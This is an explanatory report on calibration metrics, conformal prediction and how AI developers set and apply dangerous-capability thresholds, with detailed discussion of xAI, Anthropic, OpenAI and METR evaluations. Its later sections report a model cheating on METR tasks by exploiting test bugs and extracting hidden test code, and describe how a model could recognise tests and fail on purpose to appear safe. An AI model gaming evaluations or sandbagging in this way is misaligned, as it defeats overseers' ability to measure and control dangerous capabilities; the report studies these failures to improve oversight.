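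Even a testable measure can require a lot of data. According to their formula, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/0.05))) / √n of the true value with 95% probability. For this margin to be 0.05, the test set size n must be about 200,000. With a smaller test set, their procedure can't certify a trained model at a 5% limit even if its measured error is zero. The formula covers the worst case. Typical errors are much smaller, but a certificate that has to hold for any model can't be based on them.

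Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object to leaving out the stranger rules because a user can't easily verify that a simple threshold would fix the model's errors. They prove that if the comparison includes every possible rule, no metric can be fully testable and also protect people who treat forecasts as exact probabilities. They propose that users round each forecast before acting on it, which allows a metric to be testable and still protect them against every alternative rule.

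Binned ECE has a better justification than it is usually given, because twice its value limits the avoidable loss for someone who rounds forecasts to the same bins. The number of bins should grow roughly with the cube root of the sample size to balance rounding error against chance variation in the sample, which suggests about 8 bins for 500 predictions and 22 for 10,000. Bairaktari and colleagues also propose soft-binned calibration decision loss, a new metric that needs less data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another, rankECE, and also presents it as testable and actionable. These metrics let an evaluator work out what a given limit would guarantee and for whom, but none of them makes 0.05 the right limit.

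### Guaranteeing coverage instead

Conformal prediction is designed to produce a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at least as often as the user requires, not to establish that the model's probabilities are right.

Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis the same way, and the set includes those with scores no higher than the threshold.

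This works because, if the new patient resembles the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture or quality. A poor model satisfies the guarantee by listing more diagnoses, which makes its answers less useful but shows its uncertainty.

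The hospital can use the same 90% target for every model, but it has to recompute the score threshold for each one. *LEC* (2025) takes a similar approach to systems that answer only when they are confident enough. The user chooses an acceptable error rate among accepted answers, and the method uses held-out data to find the most permissive threshold that meets it.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. A method could include the right diagnosis for 98% of an easy group and 58% of a hard group and reach 90% overall, if the easy group made up four-fifths of patients. The 99 known patients and the new one must also be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. This condition fails if the hospital starts treating a different population.

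Eniolade's kidney-disease study is an extreme case of that failure. Five models trained on patients from a hospital in India had an ECE of at most 0.022 on other patients from the same dataset, in most cases after recalibration. Four of the five also met a 90% coverage target. Eniolade attributes the fifth model's 80% coverage to poor calibration, but the coverage guarantee doesn't require a well-calibrated model. With only 60 patients to set the threshold and 61 to test it, chance could explain the shortfall.

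On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76, and coverage fell to between 21% and 25%. Eniolade calls the lower rate of disease (24%, compared with 63% in the Indian data) the most direct cause. The lower rate can't be the whole explanation, because all five models ranked every sick patient above every healthy one in the original test, and changing only the share of sick patients wouldn't have affected that ranking.

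The inputs are a more likely cause. The Boston data lacked 7 of the models' 24 inputs, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian hospital. One model, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient the same diagnosis and was right for 23 of them, the number who had the disease, so it seems to have labelled everyone as sick. The Boston records are also a small demonstration set for software development. The study therefore shows that coverage can collapse when the data change, but not how far it would fall in an ordinary move between hospitals.

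A hospital that tracked coverage would notice such a collapse, but only after learning the true diagnoses. The size of the sets can sometimes give an earlier warning. One of the five models returned an empty set, meaning neither diagnosis met the threshold, for 53% of the Boston patients, compared with 3% in the original test. The logistic regression gave no such warning because it returned exactly one diagnosis for every patient, and about three-quarters of those diagnoses were wrong.

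## How do developers decide which test score signals a dangerous capability?

Developers rarely use a single test score to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. They describe the danger in words, run relevant tests, and have senior staff judge whether the results fit the description. Few companies have published a score that triggers a decision, and the best-known of these scores are round numbers.

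The developer picks a harm to prevent, describes an ability that would let a model contribute to it, finds a test of that ability, chooses a score that will count as evidence, and decides what to do about the result. At each step the developer assumes the earlier judgements are right, so a precise score can depend on a vague description of the ability.

### Describing the danger

xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, put numbers on the harm in its August 2025 framework. It paid particular attention to requests with a real risk of causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) adopted the definition in a California law, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. xAI also had two test scores that a model had to meet before release, and it left both unchanged when it changed the definition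 of harm. It had probably not derived them from the size of the harm.

Most developers describe the dangerous capability without numbers. The table below summarises thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the others from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR.

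| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
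| OpenAI, "High" | Novices | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

The baseline in the last column can change the verdict. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 3% with the best AI models of 2023, and 4% with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance compared with 2021 but raises it by only a third compared with 2023, so two developers who agree on all three figures could still disagree about whether the model gives significant help.

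A numerical threshold still requires judgement. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if AI progress doubles in speed and it is plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold in total, so doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would have expected without significant AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Somebody therefore has to estimate how quickly the field would have moved without AI researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

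### Working back from tolerable risk

A developer could instead decide how much risk is acceptable and work out which abilities would push the risk above that level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for using risk thresholds this way in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

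To turn such a limit into a capability threshold, the developer needs a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and all of them would use the new AI model. If society will tolerate at most one additional successful attack per century, or 0.01 a year, the AI model may raise each group's chance by at most 0.01/10, or 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double a group's chance of success.

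But nobody can estimate these inputs well. If 100 groups make an attempt each year, the tolerable increase shrinks to 0.01 percentage points, and the threshold becomes a 10% improvement in a group's chances of success. If only one group does, the model could make success 11 times as likely and stay within the limit. A tenfold error in one input can therefore turn a strict threshold into a very lax one, or the reverse.

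Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable and that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions, and that risk thresholds inform those capability thresholds without determining them. They still want companies to write down a tolerable level of risk, partly because this discourages companies from changing what they consider acceptable to justify a decision they want.

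This seems right even when the estimates are poor, because two experts who disagree about a capability threshold can use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the model's effect on them, or the number of attacks society should tolerate. More research might settle the first two questions, but the third is a question of values, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to answer it.

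Companies have so far done little to set risk tolerances and thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes setting tolerances and thresholds, the median score was 17% and the highest was OpenAI's 28%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 39% in this area, lower than in any of the other three. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

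xAI scored 21% for risk analysis, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it relied much more on numerical criteria. An exact number apparently earned little credit without an account of the risk behind it. But the assessment covers what companies have written down, not how well their thresholds work. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. They also describe their standard as aspirational, and they assessed the frameworks before Anthropic and xAI rewrote theirs in 2026.

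### Finding a test

Developers can't ethically test whether a model helps someone carry out a massacre, so they test related abilities. In 2025 xAI listed a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, questions about practical virology, an exercise in spotting a planted error in a laboratory protocol, and 40 hacking challenges. It also identified steps towards a biological weapon that its models should not help with, including planning, getting around supply controls, acquiring a pathogen and using laboratory methods. The biology tests cover some of the knowledge these steps require, but none measures whether a novice could complete the whole sequence with the model's help.

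A model could score well because it has memorised a lot of biology and still be a poor guide for someone who keeps making mistakes in the lab. A model with a mediocre score could also be good at finding documents, diagnosing failed experiments and keeping a project going.

The connection between test score and danger is weaker still for loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. Here xAI used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A dishonest model is harder to supervise, but the share of test questions on which it lies doesn't show how likely it is to escape control. xAI warned that a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

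Some developers don't commit to particular tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, points out that the policy contains almost nothing about the tests, which appear in the documents OpenAI publishes with its models. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

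Anthropic's reasons are plausible, since a test that was informative last year may be too easy for the next model. But a developer that picks its tests after seeing the model has more freedom to pick convenient ones, and outsiders can't say beforehand what result should make the developer act.

### Choosing the score

Comparing a model with human experts gives the score a meaning most people can understand. In 2025, xAI relied on outside assessments that found its models less able than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. On that basis, its only safeguard against cyberattacks was its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests.

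The human score is an estimate. If five experts average 60% on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 41% to 79%. A model that scores 55% could be well above or well below the average expert. There is also no general reason for danger to begin at expert level. A model that is somewhat worse than a professional hacker may still be dangerous if a criminal can run thousands of copies of it. A model that outscores virologists on written questions may lack a skill that an attacker needs.

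A controlled trial measures more directly how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Such trials suit thresholds like OpenAI's, which concern the difference a model makes to a novice. Anthropic included trials of this kind when it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

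Trials that compare people working with and without a model need many participants. Suppose 5 of 25 people succeed without the model and 10 of 25 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 40%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +45 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Even with a large trial, developers still have to decide how much help is too much, which depends on how much risk is tolerable.

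Many developers use expert judgement to combine such evidence. Microsoft, for example, chose qualitative thresholds because they can be applied more flexibly to different models while risk assessment is still immature. Experts can notice that a model failed for a trivial reason, or that several modest results together suggest a serious ability. But when experts disagree, outsiders have no fixed standard for deciding who is right.

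Round numbers are much easier to check. The coding company Magic promised that if a model exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at the end of a training run, it would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or substantially developing it further. The threshold only determines when Magic must add these measures, so a rough number is tolerable. The choice of test is more concerning, because Magic's list of possible dangers includes help with biological weapons, which a programming score indicates only indirectly.

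xAI used round numbers for a harder job. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls these thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety.

The criticism of the MASK limit seems fair, since a model that lies on 49% of the test would pass. The 1-in-20 limit is stricter, but it measures whether safeguards work rather than whether the model is capable. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing the two kinds of measurement, so that a model with a given level of ability must have safeguards with a given level of effectiveness. xAI applied the same answer-rate limit to every model, although answering 4% of restricted questions is harmless if the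 model knows little biology and could be serious if it is an expert.

Someone who keeps trying can also do much better than the average rate suggests. If every restricted question had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, a person who asked 50 times would get at least one answer about 87% of the time. The limit of 1 in 20 doesn't distinguish this case from one where the model always answers questions on a few topics and never on the rest. Repetition wouldn't help there, but anyone could get answers on those few topics.

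### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen threshold is hard to apply when the test is small. Suppose a developer treats a pass rate of 50% as a sign of danger, and a model passes 23 of 50 tasks, or 46%. Those 50 tasks are a sample of the much wider range the model might face, and its pass rate across that range could be higher or lower. The 95% interval runs from about 33% to 60%, so the result doesn't rule out a true rate above 50%.

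A model with a true success rate of 55% would score below 50% on a 50-task test about one time in five. With 500 tasks, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

A developer that wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50% must therefore require a lower score. The table shows the highest score that gives this confidence, and how often a model with a true rate of 40% would score at or below it.

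| Tasks in the test | Highest score that rules out a true rate of 50% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 40% scores this low |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% (5 passes) | 13% |
| 50 | 36% (18 passes) | 34% |
| 200 | 43.5% (87 passes) | 86% |
| 1,000 | 47.3% (473 passes) | Over 99% |

With 50 tasks, the cautious rule fails to clear a model with a true rate of 40% about two-thirds of the time. A larger test reduces both false alarms and misses, so adding tasks may help more than debating whether the threshold should be 45% or 50%.

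A model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. This is because a model with success rate p fails 20 tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^20, which is about 5% when p is 0.14. The same arithmetic applies to xAI's answer rate. To show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, a developer would need 59 questions with no answers, or 93 questions with one answer. xAI's criterion didn't specify how many questions the test must contain.

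These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 50 tasks cover ten laboratory protocols, with five tasks for each, and results for tasks on the same protocol have a correlation of 0.5. The test then carries about as much information as 17 independent tasks, and the interval around 46% widens to roughly 25% to 68%.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the test measures the wrong ability, or that testers fail to get the model's best performance. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get a model to do.

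### Making the decision

A score of 46% on 50 tasks can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the developer's rule. A developer that adds safeguards only when tests show the model has the dangerous ability would not add them at this score, but one that adds safeguards unless tests rule the ability out would.

OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra, then an upcoming model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities after internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards both during development and before release for a model that reaches a Critical threshold.

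This approach suits dangers for which a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It also gives developers a reason to run better tests, since only strong evidence can clear a model.

The decision to clear a model can still depend on opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research, but said that being confident of this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than depend on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. That was a sensible response to a borderline case, because such a report is far less burdensome than halting development and is useful even if the model is below the threshold.

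The people who weigh the evidence usually work for the company that wants to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case relies heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, consists of the company's own leaders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies 0% on involving internal auditors.

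Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. This would address the conflict of interest, but the reviewers would face the same problems with baselines, tests and small samples.

xAI has moved further towards internal judgement. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 omits both numerical release criteria and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The old numbers were weak evidence of safety, but they did let outsiders catch an inconsistency. xAI had dismissed concerns about the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant. The LessWrong critique could reply that the published limit made no exception for coding models.

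## Do capability thresholds survive changes in models and tests?

The written description of a dangerous capability can stay the same for years, but a test score used as evidence of it rarely stays meaningful that long. Models become too good for the test, and people find better ways to get results from them. A model's training data may also include the answers, or the model may detect that it is being tested, and its score can rise much faster than the danger does. Developers then have to replace the test, and sometimes they also change what they promised to do when a model crosses the threshold.

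### Time horizons

A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) measured a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Hours are easy to understand, which makes them appealing units for a threshold, such as requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete tasks that take people a week.

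METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

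where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which makes b, the slope of the logistic curve, about 0.6. The model would be over an 8-hour threshold at 50% success and far below it at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

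The right success rate for a threshold depends on the danger. A hacker who can retry until something works may need only occasional success, while a model trying to sabotage its developer unnoticed might need to succeed nearly every time.

Tasks about as long as a model's 50% horizon can also include some that it always completes and others that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model below a threshold could therefore be completely reliable at a long task that matters for safety.

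A horizon in hours also depends on which tasks METR includes. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Models do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

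Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

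The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the variation between people would move every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's earlier results as four months. At that pace, a 2.3-fold error equals nearly five months of progress. Time horizons are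 therefore fairly good for forecasting when models will reach some level, but much less reliable for deciding whether a particular model has passed a threshold of 20 or 30 hours.

The continued gains are on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

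### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer measure how capable they are. Suppose a test's longest tasks take 16 hours, and success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6. A model with a 24-hour horizon would pass about 56% of the longest tasks, and a model with a 48-hour horizon about 66%. If there are only ten such tasks, doubling the horizon adds about one pass, which could easily be luck.

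METR's own tasks reached this point in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

Saturation matters most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In June, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't establish one. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend in capabilities, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses observed in the model's work. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research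 task.

By the time it evaluated Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was judging progress on checkable tasks mainly from one hard task, together with a questionnaire and a researcher interview in which Anthropic shared information. The task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

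Anthropic also needed other evidence. Its February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size and wording, and because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

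A harder test would be better than any of these substitutes, but it would also saturate. If horizons double every four months, models will catch up in about eight months with a test whose longest tasks are four times their current horizon. Developers need time to write the tasks and have paid participants attempt them, so a new test may be nearly out of date when it is ready.

### Elicitation

A model's test score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Better elicitation can move the same model across a threshold. Before each main evaluation, METR tries different agent software on a small separate set of tasks and adjusts the software to prevent avoidable failures.

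Even allowing more attempts can move a model across a threshold. If a model has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it falls below a 50% threshold with one attempt and above it with ten. The 20% figure is relevant if a user can't tell which attempt worked, and the 89% figure is relevant if checking is easy, as it often is in hacking.

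In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Its first policy had also called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model could not cross a threshold unnoticed between rounds of tests. But Anthropic admitted that it had no method for confidently predicting what such an increase would do.

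In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. The model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR thinks the wording of the prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

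The scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its score is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% if the evaluator discards those 20 tasks. A developer with a threshold of 50% would need to choose the rule before seeing the results. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since a model that can break into its own test has shown some hacking ability.

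### Leaked and recognised tests

A model trained on a test's answers can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 20% of the tasks and can solve 40% of the others. It will score 52% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40) and cross a 50% threshold that it would miss on new tasks. METR tries to prevent this by keeping tasks private and, when it tests open models, using only services that don't retain its data.

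Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from finding the answers during the test. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such cases inflate the score, much as memorised answers do, unless reviewers catch them.

A model that recognises a test for a dangerous ability could instead lower its score by failing on purpose. If it can solve 60% of the tasks but recognises 30% of those as tests and deliberately fails them, it will score 42%. It would then fall below the 50% threshold and be classed as safe, while the weaker model with memorised answers would be flagged. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because the weaker model has the higher score.

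Developers can deal with leaked answers by writing new questions, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. For this reason, it doesn't guarantee that it can always make a strong case that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage.

### Biology scores and a laboratory trial

Even an accurate, unmanipulated score may not track harm. The best evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether leading models help beginners do laboratory work. Such models had already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

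The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

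The AI group started with OpenAI models (the GPT-4 series, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The group also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August, near the end of the trial. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

Differences between written tests and laboratory work could account for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

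A threshold based only on written tests would probably have overstated the danger of novices using these models. But the trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

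The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because that range includes 2, a developer whose threshold was a doubling of a novice's chances couldn't rule out that AI had reached it.

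The results also became outdated quickly. By the time they appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models. A slow trial can show that a test score overstates the danger from one generation of models, but it can't establish how much to adjust the scores of the next generation.

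### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed several times as its models have approached it. Before March 2025, its policy grouped the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research with the ability to dramatically speed up growth in models' effective scale, which combines computing power and better algorithms. Version 2.1 of the policy separated these into two levels and gave more detail about the safeguards for each.

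On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 described the new threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, and said the change didn't significantly affect the substance of the policy.

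The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows threefold that year, as usual, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at their usual rate of threefold a year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be roughly two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, about four to nine times. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would therefore meet the threshold on one reading but be far below it on the other.

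Since July, the policy has given two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and an acknowledgment that exceeding 2 was plausible.

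METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The table compares the figure METR calculated from the August report with its later estimates, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

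| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate for progress since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

These measurements are too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress has doubled. Treating the 95% interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the true speed-up is at least 2, before allowing for doubts about the index itself. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.7. However, the threshold requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration.

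The index could also exaggerate progress in research, because most of its tests have clear answers. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

METR had stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have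 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

On November 9, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

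Including expectations in the threshold was probably a good choice, because precise evidence of a doubling may arrive only after the faster progress has produced much stronger models, which is too late to start preparing safeguards. But outsiders can't check an expectation against a test result. This time the wording led Anthropic to declare that it had crossed the threshold, but under the same wording another company could say that it didn't expect a doubling.

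### Revision and the value of the promise

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. A policy that required METR's 2025 tasks would now depend on a test that can't measure the best models. Anthropic's April clarification removed an ambiguity that could have changed the verdict.

These reasons support changing a test or a definition, but not weakening the consequences of crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of its AI development, and public risk reports with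 outside review.

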